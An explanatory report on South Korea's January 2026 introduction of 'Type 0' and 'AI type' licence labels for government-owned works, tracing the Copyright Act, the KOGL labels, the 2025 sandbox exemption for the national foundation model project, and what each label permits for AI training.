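# South Korea's 2026 permission to train AI on government-owned works

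## Copyright in Korean government works, 2012 to 2024

On 28 January 2026, the South Korean government announced two new labels for works owned by the state, local governments and public institutions. "Type 0" allows any use of a work without conditions, while the "AI type" keeps a work's existing conditions except for AI training, Asia Business Daily reported. According to Digital Today, the government wanted to let developers train on such works without legal uncertainty. The permission applies only to works that carry one of the two labels.

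The uncertainty is a little surprising, because Korea had been opening up its government works for more than a decade. It introduced a labelling system in 2012, and since July 2014 the Copyright Act has let anyone use many state works without permission. But the Act covered fewer public bodies than its title suggests, and officials often could not tell which works their agency had the right to release for free use.

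### Copying, permission and fair use

A developer has to copy photographs or reports before training a model on them. The Korea Culture Information Service Agency (KCISA), which runs the labelling system, describes the steps in *공공저작물 이용활성화를 위한 수요 분석 연구*, a summary of its 2023 study of demand for public works. In its example, the raw data is a set of food photographs. The developer removes the blurred and low-quality ones, then adds the correct answer (such as "bibimbap") and the coordinates of the dish to each remaining photograph. The computer then trains the model by going through the collection, usually many times, and adjusting the model's internal numbers so that its answers improve. By that point the developer may have stored several copies of the same photograph.

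Large language models learn from enormous collections of text. *생성형 AI 저작권과 이중구조 보상 모델* (Yeom, 2026) describes the dispute that arose after critics accused developers of taking web documents in bulk without permission.

Collecting and storing works for AI training directly engages the reproduction right, even if nobody ever sees the copies. Korean copyright consists of moral rights and economic rights. Moral rights, which stay with the author, cover whether to publish a work, whose name goes on it and whether others may distort it. Economic rights cover the exploitation of the work, and the author can transfer them. There are seven: reproduction, public performance, public transmission, exhibition, distribution, rental and the production of derivative works such as translations and adaptations. Article 16 of the Act, in the English text in the Korea Copyright Commission's *Copyright law*,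 reserves reproduction to the author and does not require that anyone look at the result. Whether cleaning and labelling also produces a derivative work is much less clear, which matters for works whose labels forbid changes.

The Act has an exception for temporary copies that a computer makes while someone uses a work (Article 35-2). It covers only the copying needed for smooth and efficient information processing, and it does not apply if the underlying use infringes copyright. The exception is hard to apply to a training archive that a company keeps for months.

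That leaves two routes for a developer. One is a licence, meaning permission from the rights holder to use a work on stated terms while the holder keeps the rights. The other is fair use, a general exception that entered the Act in December 2011. It stands in Article 35-5 of the Act as listed by the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (2024); older translations number it 35-3. A person may use a work without permission if the use does not conflict with the work's normal exploitation and does not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Four factors go into that judgment:

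- the purpose and character of the use
- the type and nature of the work
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is
- the effect on the work's current or potential market or value

Courts weigh the fair use factors case by case, after the copying has taken place, so a company deciding whether to copy a million documents can't be sure beforehand that it is allowed to. The law firm Shin & Kim's *「생성형 인공지능의 저작물 학습에 대한 저작권법상 “공정이용” 안내서」 발간* (2026) likewise describes the test as having lacked sufficiently clear criteria. Permission in advance is much more useful to a developer than a good argument later, and the Copyright Act seemed to provide it for government works.

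### Article 24-2 of the Copyright Act

The amendment that added Article 24-2 ("Free Use of Public Works") dates from 30 December 2013 and took effect on 1 July 2014. The rationale was that taxpayers had already paid for works that the state or a local government produced from its budget, so they should be able to use them freely. The commentary in the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism's guidelines on managing public works, *공공저작물 저작권 관리 및 이용 지침* (2019), cites a June 2013 parliamentary report for this rationale.

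Article 7 excludes statutes, treaties, ordinances, official notices and court judgments from copyright, along with the state's own compilations and translations of them, so people could use these texts freely without the amendment. Article 24-2 concerns other government works, such as photographs, research reports, brochures, films and maps.

Its first paragraph lets anyone use a work without permission if the state or a local government produced it as part of official duties and has made it public, or if the state or a local government holds its economic rights in full under a contract. The paragraph does not limit the purpose of use, so commercial use is also allowed, and Article 36 extends the permission to translation, arrangement and adaptation.

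Four exceptions follow, and the ministry's commentary explains how it reads them:

- Works with information on national security. The ministry has in mind material whose spread could do serious harm, such as leaked defence secrets. Press releases that the defence ministry writes for the public do not count.
- Works that concern an individual's privacy or confidential business information. For the latter the ministry borrows the definition of a trade secret from unfair competition law.
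- Works with information whose disclosure another statute restricts. Here the ministry refers to the categories in Article 9 of the Official Information Disclosure Act, among them pending trials and unfinished internal decisions.
- Works that an agency has registered with the Korea Copyright Commission, the public body that keeps the copyright register, and manages as state or local government property.

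Unlike the other three exceptions, the property exception depends on what an agency has done with a work, so a user cannot tell from reading the work whether it applies. Under the third paragraph of Article 24-2, the agency may still release such a work if it thinks free use is necessary.

A user who relies on Article 24-2 must name the source. Article 37 requires this of anyone who uses a work under this part of the Act, with exemptions for listed provisions such as those on news reporting, private copying and temporary computer copies. Article 24-2 is not on the list. The user must also give the author's name if the work bears one. The source need only be indicated in a manner and to an extent that are reasonable in the circumstances, but the text does not make clear whether a single notice for a whole training set would be enough.

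Read literally, these articles already allowed some commercial AI training on government works. From July 2014, a company could copy a ministry's published photographs into a commercial training set without permission, provided that it named the source and none of the four exceptions applied. The articles are worded generally and do not specifically address machine use.

The second paragraph of Article 24-2, which covers the works of public institutions, only empowers the state to adopt policies that encourage their use. It does not give users permission, so they need a licence, which in practice the label provides. In Korean law a public institution is a body other than the state or a local government that the finance minister has designated under Article 4 of the Act on the Management of Public Institutions. There were 316 in 2015, including state-owned companies, fund managers and agencies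 that carry out government tasks. The minister may not designate the broadcasters KBS and EBS, or bodies that local governments set up and help run.

Scholars soon found fault with the provision. Joung (2014), in *기록정보서비스 관점에서 공공저작물 자유이용 법제화의 의미와 한계에 대한 고찰*, objected from the viewpoint of archives that it applied to too few bodies and only to works already made public. Most of what public bodies write in the course of their duties, she argued, is never published. A legal review, *공공저작물의 자유이용과 관련된 법적 문제 및그 대응방안*, criticised the legal concept of a public work as unclear and the relation between the Copyright Act, the State Property Act and the statute on public data as complicated.

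### The labels and the 2019 guidelines

The Korea Open Government License, or KOGL (Gonggong Nuri in Korean), is older than Article 24-2, and its website opened in 2012. The ministry designed it as a standard licence for public works only, with simpler terms than the Creative Commons licences that private authors use. Once an agency attaches one of four labels to a work, nobody has to ask permission to use it. The table follows the short English wording in the National Institute of Korean Language's *Korea Open Government License(KOGL) information*.

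| Label | Must the user name the source? | Commercial use | Changes and derivative works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Type 2 | Yes | Barred | Allowed |
| Type 3 | Yes | Allowed | Barred |
| Type 4 | Yes | Barred | Barred |

KCISA also lists a separate mark for works whose copyright has expired, which carries no conditions.

The licence terms require users to credit the source by giving the institution, the author if the work names one, and the year of publication, with a link where possible. If the file is free on the agency's site, users must say so. They may not suggest that the agency sponsors the new product. Breaching any condition ends the licence automatically, and the user must stop using the work at once. The agency does not guarantee the work's accuracy or continued supply, and it accepts no liability for loss.

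This is easy enough for a teacher with one photograph but harder for someone assembling a training set, and that difficulty became one of the reasons for the changes of 2025 and 2026.

On 31 January 2019, the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism issued guidelines for how agencies should handle public works. The guidelines define a public work as one in which the state, a local government or a public institution holds all or part of the economic rights. This is wider than Article 24-2, which covers contract works only where the agency holds all of those rights. For a partly owned work, the agency asks the other owner to agree to a label, and if the other owner refuses, the work stays closed.

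Each agency had to appoint an officer for public works and publish the officer's contact details. It had to check the rights in the works it held and keep a record of those rights in a database until protection expired, normally 70 years after publication for the agency's own works. It had to supply labelled works free of charge, apart from direct costs such as printing, and could not sign contracts that gave a third party exclusive rights in those works.

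The ministry's rule was to use Type 1 where an agency held all the economic rights and no exception applied. Types 2 to 4 were for particular difficulties, such as possible harm to the public interest from changes or commercial use, or a serious effect on the institution's survival. Public institutions could also leave a work unlabelled if free use would seriously disrupt their duties or if they could not avoid charging a fee, provided they registered the work with the Korea Copyright Commission. The commentary's examples include a bank of examination questions and publications whose sales bring in a large share of the institution's income.

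The ministry's guidelines include a model copyright notice for websites, in which agencies ask users to consult the responsible official before using any material without a label. This is correct for a public institution's work, but not for a published ministry report that falls under Article 24-2, because the Act already permits its use with or without a label. A cautious company that read such a notice would presumably have consulted the official or looked for material elsewhere.

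The larger weakness was in the contracts. Agencies commission much of what they publish, and under the government's standard conditions for service contracts, the agency and the contractor jointly own the result unless they agree otherwise. Even an agency that buys "all economic rights" may not get the right to make derivative works, because Article 45 of the Act presumes that the transfer excludes that right unless the contract expressly mentions it. This presumption does not apply to computer programs. The ministry therefore told agencies to name the right in their contracts. An agency that holds every economic right in a photograph may still need the consent of the people in it, because their portrait rights are separate from copyright.

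### Public works and public data

A related category, public data, has its own statute, the Act on the Promotion of the Provision and Use of Public Data. Public data consists of databases, electronic files and other material that public bodies create or acquire for their legal purposes and hold in electronic form. It is defined by its form, whereas a public work is an original creation in which a public body holds economic rights.

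Public data and public works overlap. A table of bare measurements is public data but not a work, while a statue or a printed poster can be a public work but is not public data. A digital photograph or a research report in a PDF file can be both, in which case the agency has to follow two statutes. The Public Data Act also binds some bodies, including schools and local public corporations, that can choose whether to follow the 2019 guidelines.

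Under the Public Data Act, an agency may not forbid or restrict commercial use, outside limited exceptions, but Types 2 and 4 do forbid it. The ministry recognised this conflict and concluded that an agency holding all the rights in a work should generally not apply either label unless an exception in one of the two statutes covers the work. Copyright also hindered release, since an agency that did not know who owned a report had an obvious reason to withhold it. Of 1,090 decisions to refuse a request as of 30 November 2015, 701 (about 64 percent) concerned copyright works, according to figures in the ministry's commentary from the secretariat of the committee that mediates public data disputes.

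### How agencies kept track of their rights

A small interview study, Seo and Joung's *공공저작물로서 정부간행물 자유이용 촉진을 위한 저작권정보 관리에 관한 연구* (2022), examined whether agencies did know. Seo and Joung questioned 17 central government officials by email between April and June 2022, with some follow-up by telephone. They approached the 20 agencies with the most publications in the National Archives' collection for 2014 to 2020. Replies came from ten officials who managed records or publications, at nine of those agencies, and from seven who had produced publications, at three of the nine.

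The official who produced a publication decided whether it was a public work and which label it should carry. Most did so just before applying to the National Archives for a publication number. Of the seven producers, three described the decision as difficult, two did not know exactly how to make it, and one reported no trouble. Some publications contained pictures whose owners nobody could trace. One official admitted that people sometimes simply repeated what their predecessor had done, and another mentioned documents whose release was likely to start needless arguments.

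Only three of the nine agencies told Seo and Joung that they kept copyright information on their publications, two in internal systems and one in an Excel file. The National Archives' own metadata standard requires public work status and KOGL type for publications, but the government's records management system had no fields for them. The application form for a publication number had no fields for them either. The only permission it covered was for the National Archives to put the text online, which gives readers no right to reuse it. At least one official confused this permission with permission to reuse. As a result of these gaps, some government websites showed one KOGL type on the page and another on the document itself.

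Joint ownership produced the most serious error. Seo and Joung found that agencies often published contractors' reports under Type 4 while the contractor still owned half the rights. A co-owning agency may use the report for its own work, but it cannot license the public to use it without the contractor's agreement. If it attaches a label anyway, someone who follows the label's terms exactly can still infringe the contractor's copyright. Labels were therefore only as reliable as the agency's paperwork, and a few wrong ones would be enough to cause trouble for a company copying thousands of reports.

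Their main proposal was to amend the Act so that every work under the first paragraph of Article 24-2 must carry Type 1, unless one of the listed exceptions applies. At the time, the duty to label came from the ministry's guidelines, which did not have the force of statute. A compulsory label, they argued, would show users which publications were free to use and would push officials to secure full rights from contractors instead of settling for joint ownership. They also wanted copyright fields in the records systems and on the application form. All seven producers and seven of the ten records and publications staff favoured adding the KOGL type to the form, while two of the staff thought it duplicated existing work.

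Seventeen people cannot represent the whole Korean government, and the agencies that agreed to take part may well have been more conscientious than the rest. The study also left out photographs and films. But the missing database fields are a matter of record and do not depend on the sample. The proposal would have fixed only part of the problem. It did not cover public institutions, whose works fall under the second paragraph, and Type 1 still requires every user to name the source. Other scholars whom Seo and Joung cite had wanted to go further and remove copyright protection from state works, following the model of the United States and Germany.

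### Supply and demand before the AI labels

KCISA's 2023 figures suggest that fonts were the labelled works most in demand before AI training became the main argument for opening such works. Downloads of free government fonts peaked at about 270,000 in 2022 and reached about 190,000 in the first eleven months of 2023. Fonts also accounted for 57 percent of the search terms that brought people to the KOGL site. KCISA suggests that lawsuits over commercial fonts contributed to this demand. Microsoft included two of the government fonts in Office 365.

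Between 2018 and 2023 users downloaded 83,600 works other than fonts at least once, or 57.4 percent of the works in the site's database of original files. That implies the database held roughly 146,000 works, far fewer than developers use to train large models, though agencies' own websites held many more labelled works. Only 22 works, mostly photographs on tourism and travel, passed 1,000 downloads.

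Education accounted for 42.9 percent of uses, apps and websites for 28.9 percent and new businesses for 10.7 percent. When asked what they wanted more of, users most often chose photographs (32.8 percent), 3D works (12.9 percent) and fonts (11.2 percent). The users appear to be teachers, designers and small firms choosing one item at a time.

The same document describes AI training as a demand still to be developed. The government had its own programme to build training datasets, with a planned budget of about 2.6 trillion won up to 2025. These datasets have separate terms of use and do not necessarily consist of public works. KCISA pointed out that few companies could afford to build such large datasets alone, and that anyone who collected the material risked infringing copyright. It recommended selecting public works suitable for training, starting with photographs and video.

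## Why the old labels did not fit AI training, and the 2025 trial

The terms of the four original KOGL labels suit a person who uses one work visibly, such as by putting a photograph on a poster. A company that trains a model uses millions of works, and the product it sells rarely resembles any of them.

LG AI Research's *AI Compliance*, a June 2025 presentation on the legal risks of training data, describes how developers train a model on a text. The developer first extracts plain text from a document. A program then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. In the presentation's example, "I love artificial intelligence!" becomes six tokens, including "arti" and "ficial", and then six numbers. The developer can still turn these numbers back into the sentence. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, and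 LG AI Research marks that step as irreversible.

The company normally keeps the earlier stages, though. Cleaning and tokenising a large collection takes months and costs hundreds of millions of won, according to LG AI Research, so most companies store the result for the next version of the model. A court may later require a company to disclose this data. LG AI Research cited a January 2025 order in which a US federal court required OpenAI to show a group of authors a complete dataset used for GPT-4, and warned that companies might have to keep records of where their data came from.

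### Naming the source

All four labels require users to name the source. A developer can do this for a dataset by storing a line of source information with each document and publishing the lines as a list. For 11 million works, at a hundred characters each, the list would be 1.1 billion characters long. That is too long for anyone to read in full, but a company could still post it on a website.

Crediting the sources behind a model's answers is difficult because every training document shifts the same weights by tiny amounts, and the model contains no record of which document changed which weight. When the model answers a question about housing subsidies, the company cannot reliably tell which ministry's press releases contributed.

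A company that trained on labelled works and named no sources therefore clearly breached the licence. It is doubtful whether one long list of sources would have been enough, and even more doubtful whether every answer had to include a credit. Digital Today reported that companies had complained to the government that, because they had to cite a source for each work, they could not be certain they were allowed to train on public works at all.

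The doubt mattered more because a mistake would be hard to undo. If a breach ends the licence, a teacher can take down the poster, but a developer that deletes a report from its archive has no simple way to remove it from the model's weights. It might have to train the model again without the report.

LG AI Research grades all its training data for legal risk. Data that comes with a duty to give notice gets a good grade if the company can comply and a poor one if it can't. A licence that the owner can withdraw at will also counts as high-risk, because a withdrawal could disrupt the use or updating of a finished model.

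### The ban on changes

Types 3 and 4 prohibit modification, but a training pipeline modifies nearly everything that goes into it. Some steps conflict with the ban more seriously than others.

The clearest breach comes late in the process, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. They use pairs of requests and good responses, such as LG AI Research's example of a news article paired with a one-paragraph summary. A developer who summarizes or translates a Type 3 report, or turns it into questions and answers, makes a new text from it, even if another model does the writing. Types 3 and 4 forbid both changes and derivative works, and it is hard to see how a company could argue that such texts are neither.

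It is less certain whether the label forbids cleaning the text. The developer removes page numbers and tables damaged in the conversion from PDF, and splits long reports into passages. Read literally, the label forbids this too, but no reader sees the altered version, and the remaining words are still the author's.

Tokenising looks more like saving a photograph in a different file format, since the developer can reverse it. The weights are the hardest to classify. LG AI Research described training data as undergoing alteration "or" the creation of a derivative work, without deciding which. It also noted that altering a work can affect the author's moral right to its integrity.

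Its grading scale gives the best grade to full permission to change the data and create derivative works. Permission for changes that fall short of a derivative work comes next, then unknown terms, and an explicit ban on any change comes last. A Type 3 report would presumably get the lowest grade, regardless of what a court might eventually decide about tokens.

### The ban on commercial use

The conflict is clearest for Types 2 and 4, which bar commercial use. A company that copies Type 2 reports to train a model it will sell by subscription is using the reports commercially, even though no customer receives a copy of them.

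Some cases are still doubtful, such as a university that trains a model purely for research, or a company that gives its model away and earns money only from advice on how to run it. LG AI Research gives its best grade to data with unrestricted commercial rights and its next best to data it may use for internal research, but research models often become products later. If a company trains an experimental model on Type 2 works and decides a year later to sell it, the company can't separate the influence of those works from everything else in the weights.

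### Breaking the label without knowing whether one breaks the law

Breaching a label's terms did not necessarily infringe copyright, because Article 24-2 still allowed the use of many published works of the state and local governments. It did not cover the works of public institutions or reports that an agency owned jointly with a contractor. To use those, a company that could not meet the label's conditions had to rely on fair use.

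Fair use gave companies little certainty when planning AI training. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *[Exclusive] Government to Ease Data Regulations Hindering AI Training* quoted an industry official who thought developers could already use works under the fair use clause but needed the courts to interpret it definitively. A company that trained AI on a public institution's Type 4 report could therefore be fairly sure it was breaking the label's terms without knowing whether it was breaking the law.

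These problems were worse for large collections, because the conditions differed from one label to the next. Asia Business Daily's *New "AI Type" Introduced for Public Works... Lowering Barriers for AI Training* gives this variation as the reason public works were difficult to use for large-scale training. A developer had to sort its collection by label or treat all of it as Type 4. Sorting depended on accurate labels, and the labels were not always accurate.

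Companies put the complaint to the government on 25 July 2025, at a meeting on data regulation in Seoul. Asia Business Daily's *"Need for AI Training Without Lawsuit Risks"...Companies Propose Solutions for Data Regulation* reports that the companies did not know where public data was or whether they could use it, and that they feared lawsuits if they used it carelessly. The meeting covered many kinds of data, including CCTV footage and broadcast video, so the labels were only part of the problem.

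Kim Sunghoon, chief executive of the AI company Upstage, wanted textbooks, college entrance exams and civil service exams, but could not find anyone to tell him how to buy them or what they cost. Some of this material would have been hard to get under any label, because public institutions may withhold their exam questions.

The companies also wanted a faster route than new legislation, which they expected to take at least a year. They asked for a regulatory sandbox, which exempts named participants from a rule for a trial period, or for changes to enforcement decrees, which the government can amend without parliament. Choi Hongseop of Maum AI suggested letting companies train immediately and deciding later how they could use the result. He also proposed state-backed insurance against lawsuits over training data. Ryu Jemyung, the second vice minister of science and ICT, replied that the government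 would build consensus through trials, including sandboxes. Seven weeks later, the government approved a sandbox for public works.

### The sovereign foundation model project

The trial served a national project that the Ministry of Science and ICT was starting, to build large general-purpose AI models in Korea. English reports call the project the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, K-LLM or the World Best LLM project. According to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), the aim is a world-class Korean model that would reduce the country's technological, cultural and economic dependence on foreign ones.

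The ministry runs the project as a competition. It gives the selected teams graphics processors, money for building and processing data, a share in jointly purchased data and the right to call themselves a "K-AI company". It evaluates them every six months until 2027, reducing the number of teams as it goes. Financial News' *Five K-LLM teams release AI training data for free* (2026) lists the five teams in the first round as NAVER Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Each led a consortium.

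The ministry started looking for data before it had chosen the teams. Asia Business Daily's *"Collecting Training Data for Domestic AI"... Government Seeks Public-Private Data Providers* describes an open call, from 23 June to 21 July 2025, for public and private institutions to offer good data, free or paid. The ministry promised to help with processing costs and to reimburse the use of some paid copyrighted material. Each provider would sign an agreement with the development teams and two state agencies, the National Information Society Agency (NIA) and the Korea Data Agency, setting out the conditions, scope, cost and responsibilities in advance to minimise disputes.

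Signing a separate agreement with each owner is a sensible way to obtain a broadcaster's archive, but it is a slow way to collect press releases from every public body in the country. Government writing is attractive material for a Korean model because there is a lot of it, it is mostly in careful Korean, and it deals with the laws, places and services that Korean users ask about. The works were already on public websites under a standard licence, but the licence's conditions were the obstacle to training on them.

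### The September 2025 exemption

On 11 September 2025, a regulatory sandbox committee approved a request from the NIA to process public works and use them for the project. MLex's *South Korea allows use of nearly 12 million public works for AI* (2025) lists news releases and publications of the government and public organisations as examples of the material, and names the five consortia as recipients. The NIA, rather than the consortia, made the request. One agency could gather and process the works once for all five, which matters because most of the works are scattered across agencies' own websites.

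The legal basis for the September decision was most likely the ICT convergence law. Kwon (2026), a patent attorney at the law firm Hwawoo, names it in *[AI & LAW] AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* as the statute behind temporary permits and trial exemptions for AI products and services. This is consistent with Digital Today's description of the decision as a pilot exemption under the sandbox, but neither Digital Today nor MLex cites an article of the law. Neither reports an end date or special conditions for the exemption.

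Digital Today reported that the trial covered about 11 million items under Types 1 and 3, a third of the 33.4 million KOGL items. MLex reported "nearly 12 million" at the time of the decision, which would be just under 36 percent. Neither report explains the difference, but either way some 21 to 22 million labelled works stayed outside the trial.

If the government thought even Type 1 works needed an exemption, it presumably saw the duty to name the source as a real obstacle to training. For Type 3 works, the exemption also had to address the ban on changes, and MLex's summary does mention permission to process the works as well as to use them.

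Neither report includes an official reason for leaving out Types 2 and 4. Both types bar commercial use, and four of the five teams were led by commercial companies or their subsidiaries, and the fifth by the LG group's research arm. A likely explanation is that the government was willing to relax conditions that training could not practically meet, but not to override agencies that had refused commercial use. Another possible reason is that many Type 4 reports belonged partly to contractors, as Seo and Joung had found, so the government had no right to give them away.

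If the 11 million items were all the Type 1 and Type 3 works, about two thirds of labelled works barred commercial use. That would be a poor result for guidelines that had made Type 1 the normal choice since 2019. But the trial may have covered only some works of those two types, such as text, in which case the share is lower.

The exemption also gave the teams only limited protection. Kwon, writing about sandboxes in general, compares such an exemption to a conditional permit for an experiment. It covers only the rules and scope named in the official designation, and it does not remove all other duties, including those under copyright and privacy law. The participant must tell users about the designation and how long it lasts. The authorities can halt the trial if the participant breaks the conditions or endangers people's lives, health or safety, and the participant can still be liable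 for damages. A contractor who owned half of a wrongly labelled report could therefore probably still have sued.

### What the teams did with the works, and who was left out

Little public evidence shows what the five teams did with the material. The closest thing to an account is Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026), which lists the datasets each team built with public money and released in August 2026, but does not trace any of them to the exempted works. Without that link, nobody outside the project can judge whether 11 million government documents made a Korean model noticeably better, or even whether all five teams trained on them.

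This is a weakness by Kwon's standard, which is whether a trial leaves enough evidence to write the next rule. He also warns that if an exemption stays temporary and covers only a few companies, the next company faces the same uncertainty. That happened with public works. Universities and start-ups outside the five consortia had the same four labels and the same vague fair use clause on 12 September 2025 as on 10 September. Even the five teams' position was not secure for long, because the project was designed to drop participants every six months, and the reports on the exemption do not cover whether a dropped team could keep using the works.

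The government acknowledged the wider problem within days. *South Korea promises swift easing of regulations on AI developers' data use* (Yoo, 2025) reported that, after President Lee Jae Myung's first meeting on deregulation on 15 September, the government promised fair use guidelines and changes to related laws as early as November.

On 27 November the Office for Government Policy Coordination published a plan with 67 tasks for AI regulation. Asia Business Daily's *Opening Public Data for AI Training... Task Force to Launch This Year* reports that one task was to create a new category of public works for AI training, to clarify whether AI companies could use them. So eleven weeks after the exemption, the government still treated the question as open for everyone else. It planned to create the category before the end of November but was two months late.

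## The January 2026 decision and its two new labels

The culture and science ministries jointly presented the two labels at the fourth meeting of ministers whose work involves science and technology. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, presided. Asia Business Daily reported that the government finalised its "Plan to Expand the Use of Public Works for AI Training" at the meeting.

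The meeting took place on 28 January 2026, although Digital Today's article on the labels dated it 24 January. Digital Today's article on the full agenda gave 28 January, and the culture ministry's press release has the same date. That morning, MLex's *South Korea to set up one-stop support hub* (2026) reported that the science ministry had announced its plans at the meeting on Wednesday. The 28th was a Wednesday, while the 24th was a Saturday.

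The labels appear to have taken effect on the same day. A month later, The Asia Business Daily's *Commercial Crawling Also Allowed If Criteria Are Met* reported that the culture ministry had introduced both on 28 January and begun applying them. In February, Jin-ho Lee of Digital Today also described them as newly established. The KOGL website had a page on Type 0 by 28 January.

Besides government-owned works, the ministers discussed a research investment strategy for 2026 to 2030, information security and a "K-Moonshot" science programme. Digital Today reported that 33 ministries, agencies and commissions planned to spend 2.4 trillion won on AI projects, five times as much as the year before.

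### Type 0

Type 0 has no conditions, so anyone may use, change or sell a Type 0 work for any purpose without naming its source. Type 1 already allowed commercial use and changes, and differs only in requiring users to name the source.

A full credit takes up about two lines of text for each work, judging by the sample in OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Korea Open Government License*.

Crediting every agency is impractical for OpenStreetMap as well as for AI developers. OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit, and it combines thousands of sources. Maps made from it normally carry one short credit to "OpenStreetMap contributors", with no room for a line about each Korean agency. OpenStreetMap Wiki treats Type 1 data as unusable unless the agency gives explicit permission, partly because of the credit and partly because the Type 1 terms do not expressly allow users to pass the data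 on under a different licence. It rates Type 0 as compatible, so the new label could be useful outside AI too. However, the wiki's editors have flagged the page's accuracy as disputed, and the project's licensing policy is deliberately cautious, so these ratings do not settle what Korean law allows.

How much Type 0 adds to the Copyright Act depends on who owns the work. If a ministry labels a published report Type 0, the user can rely on the licence instead of Article 24-2, and presumably no longer has to name the source or consider the article's exceptions. Article 24-2 does not permit free use of works owned by public institutions, so permission to use those works comes entirely from the Type 0 label.

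The ministry also merged the separate mark for works whose copyright had expired into Type 0. Type 0 now covers both those works and works that an agency still owns but lets people use without conditions. Users can treat the two kinds alike unless an agency later tries to restore conditions on a work it owns. It can't do that to a work whose copyright has expired.

### The AI type

An agency always shows the AI type beside one of Types 1 to 4. The AI type lifts all of that label's conditions for AI training, but they still apply to every other use.

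The AI type therefore removes different conditions depending on the label it accompanies. With Type 1, it removes only the duty to name the source. With Type 2, it removes that duty and the ban on commercial use, and with Type 3, it removes that duty and the ban on changes. With Type 4, it removes all three conditions, so a Type 4 work with the AI type is as free to use for training as a Type 0 work.

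This settles most arguments about what a developer does to a text. If a work carries the AI type alongside Type 3, a company may change it for training, so it no longer needs to know whether tokenising a report counts as a change. If the AI type appears alongside Type 2, the company may also sell a model that began as an experiment.

An agency gives up less with the AI type than with Type 0. Suppose a public institution earns part of its income from a statistical yearbook. It would be reluctant to choose Type 0, because any publisher could then reprint the yearbook and sell it for less. With Type 4 and the AI type, the institution can let companies train on the yearbook and still forbid reprints. It might still lose some sales if customers ask a chatbot for the figures instead of buying the book. But a language model is a fairly unreliable substitute for a table of statistics, so many agencies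 would probably find the AI type easier to accept.

Anyone may rely on either label, and Digital Today mentions both individuals and companies. The 2025 trial covered only Type 1 and Type 3 works, and only the five consortia in the sovereign foundation model project could use them. The AI type can also make Type 2 and Type 4 works available to everyone.

### What each label allows

The table compares the labels for three uses. For Types 1 to 4, the entries on republishing and changing works follow the English terms in the Cultural Heritage Administration's *Types and Mark Design for KOGL*, under which users pay no fee for any of the four. "Unclear" means that a company could not be confident of meeting the label's conditions, though training might still be legal under Article 24-2 or fair use.

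| Label | Train a model for sale | Republish exact copies | Publish a changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | Yes | Yes, including for sale | Yes, including for sale |
| Type 1 | Unclear, because of the duty to name the source | Yes, including for sale, with the source | Yes, including for sale, with the source |
| Type 2 | No | Only non-commercially, with the source | Only non-commercially, with the source |
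| Type 3 | Unclear, because of the duty to name the source and the ban on changes | Yes, including for sale, with the source | No |
| Type 4 | No | Only non-commercially, with the source | No |
| Types 1 to 4 with the AI type | Yes | Same as without the AI type | Same as without the AI type |

### One company, four documents

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot that it will sell by subscription. It also has a small publishing business and would like to sell printed copies of public documents. It holds four:

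- **A city's walking guide, Type 0.** The label clearly permits both training the chatbot and selling copies. The company does not have to name the city in either case.
- **A ministry's farming handbook, Type 1.** The company may sell copies if it prints a proper credit. The label does not clearly permit training, because nobody has established what naming the source would mean for a chatbot.
- **A public research institute's report on housing, Type 4.** The label permits neither training a commercial chatbot nor selling copies. The company may give away exact copies with a credit, provided that it does so non-commercially. To train on the report, it would have to get the institute's permission or rely on fair use. Article 24-2 does not help, because the institute is not part of the state or a local government.
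- **The same institute's yearbook, Type 4 with the AI type.** The label clearly permits training but still forbids selling copies. The company may presumably turn the yearbook into questions and answers to train the chatbot, but it may not publish them as a quiz book.

The company can therefore train on the yearbook but not sell it. It can sell the handbook, but it can't be sure that it is allowed to train on it. Before January 2026, a developer looking for the safest material would have started with Type 1, which had the fewest conditions. Now a Type 4 work with the AI type is safer to train on than a Type 1 work without it. An agency that put Type 1 on everything it owned, as the ministry's 2019 guidelines recommended, has to relabel its works before developers benefit from the change.

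### Agencies have to apply the labels

The plan gives agencies two more labels to choose from, Type 0 and the AI type. A government work becomes free for AI training under the plan only when the agency that holds it applies one of these labels. Digital Today reports that anyone may train on public works with either label.

An agency can add the AI type to a report it published ten years ago, but the report does not get the label automatically. If it carried only Type 4 on 27 January, it still carried only Type 4 on 29 January unless the agency had changed it. Some of the coverage makes this easy to miss. Asia Business Daily wrote that the AI type "allows even existing works to be freely used" for training, which is true in the sense that agencies can add the label to those works.

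Agencies do have to relabel one group of older works. According to the KOGL site, they must replace the abolished mark for expired copyright with Type 0 on every work that carried the mark before the notice of the change. Developers could already lawfully use these works because the copyright had expired, but the works will now carry a label that developers will be looking for.

None of the reports on the plan mentions a similar duty for works under Types 1 to 4, which made up almost all of the 33.4 million labelled items the government counted in 2025. If officials spent one minute checking each item, they would need about 557,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work for one person. Relabelling a whole series at once, such as all of a ministry's press releases, would be much faster. This is reasonable when the ministry's own staff wrote the whole series, but it is risky for research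 reports, because contractors may own half the rights in some of them.

A joint owner's consent to Type 4 may not cover the AI type either. A contractor that agreed in 2020 to free non-commercial copying of its report did not agree to let companies train commercial models on it, so the agency would have to ask again. An agency also cannot waive someone else's rights by labeling a work.

The new labels at least make sorting simpler for developers, who can now keep everything labeled Type 0 or the AI type and leave the rest. A developer's collection will be small if agencies relabel slowly, but the developer will know on what basis it holds each document.

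The company would be wise to keep a dated record of the labels too. Under the Type 1 terms, in OpenStreetMap Wiki's translation, the conditions for a work may change, but someone who used the work before the change may keep using it on the old terms for the same purpose. If the same rule covers the AI type, a company that trained on a report in 2026 could train its next model on that report even after the agency had withdrawn the label. But the company would probably have to show that it had used the report while the label was still in place.

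### The promised measures

The ministries announced four measures to support the labels, according to Digital Today. Three deal with the supply of works, and the fourth is an advice desk for users.

**Credit in agency evaluations.** The government said it would review incentives so that evaluations of public agencies reflect their efforts to open public works, but it did not promise to introduce such incentives. The review addresses a real problem, because an official who opens a report gains little personally but may have to deal with complaints if the label turns out to be wrong.

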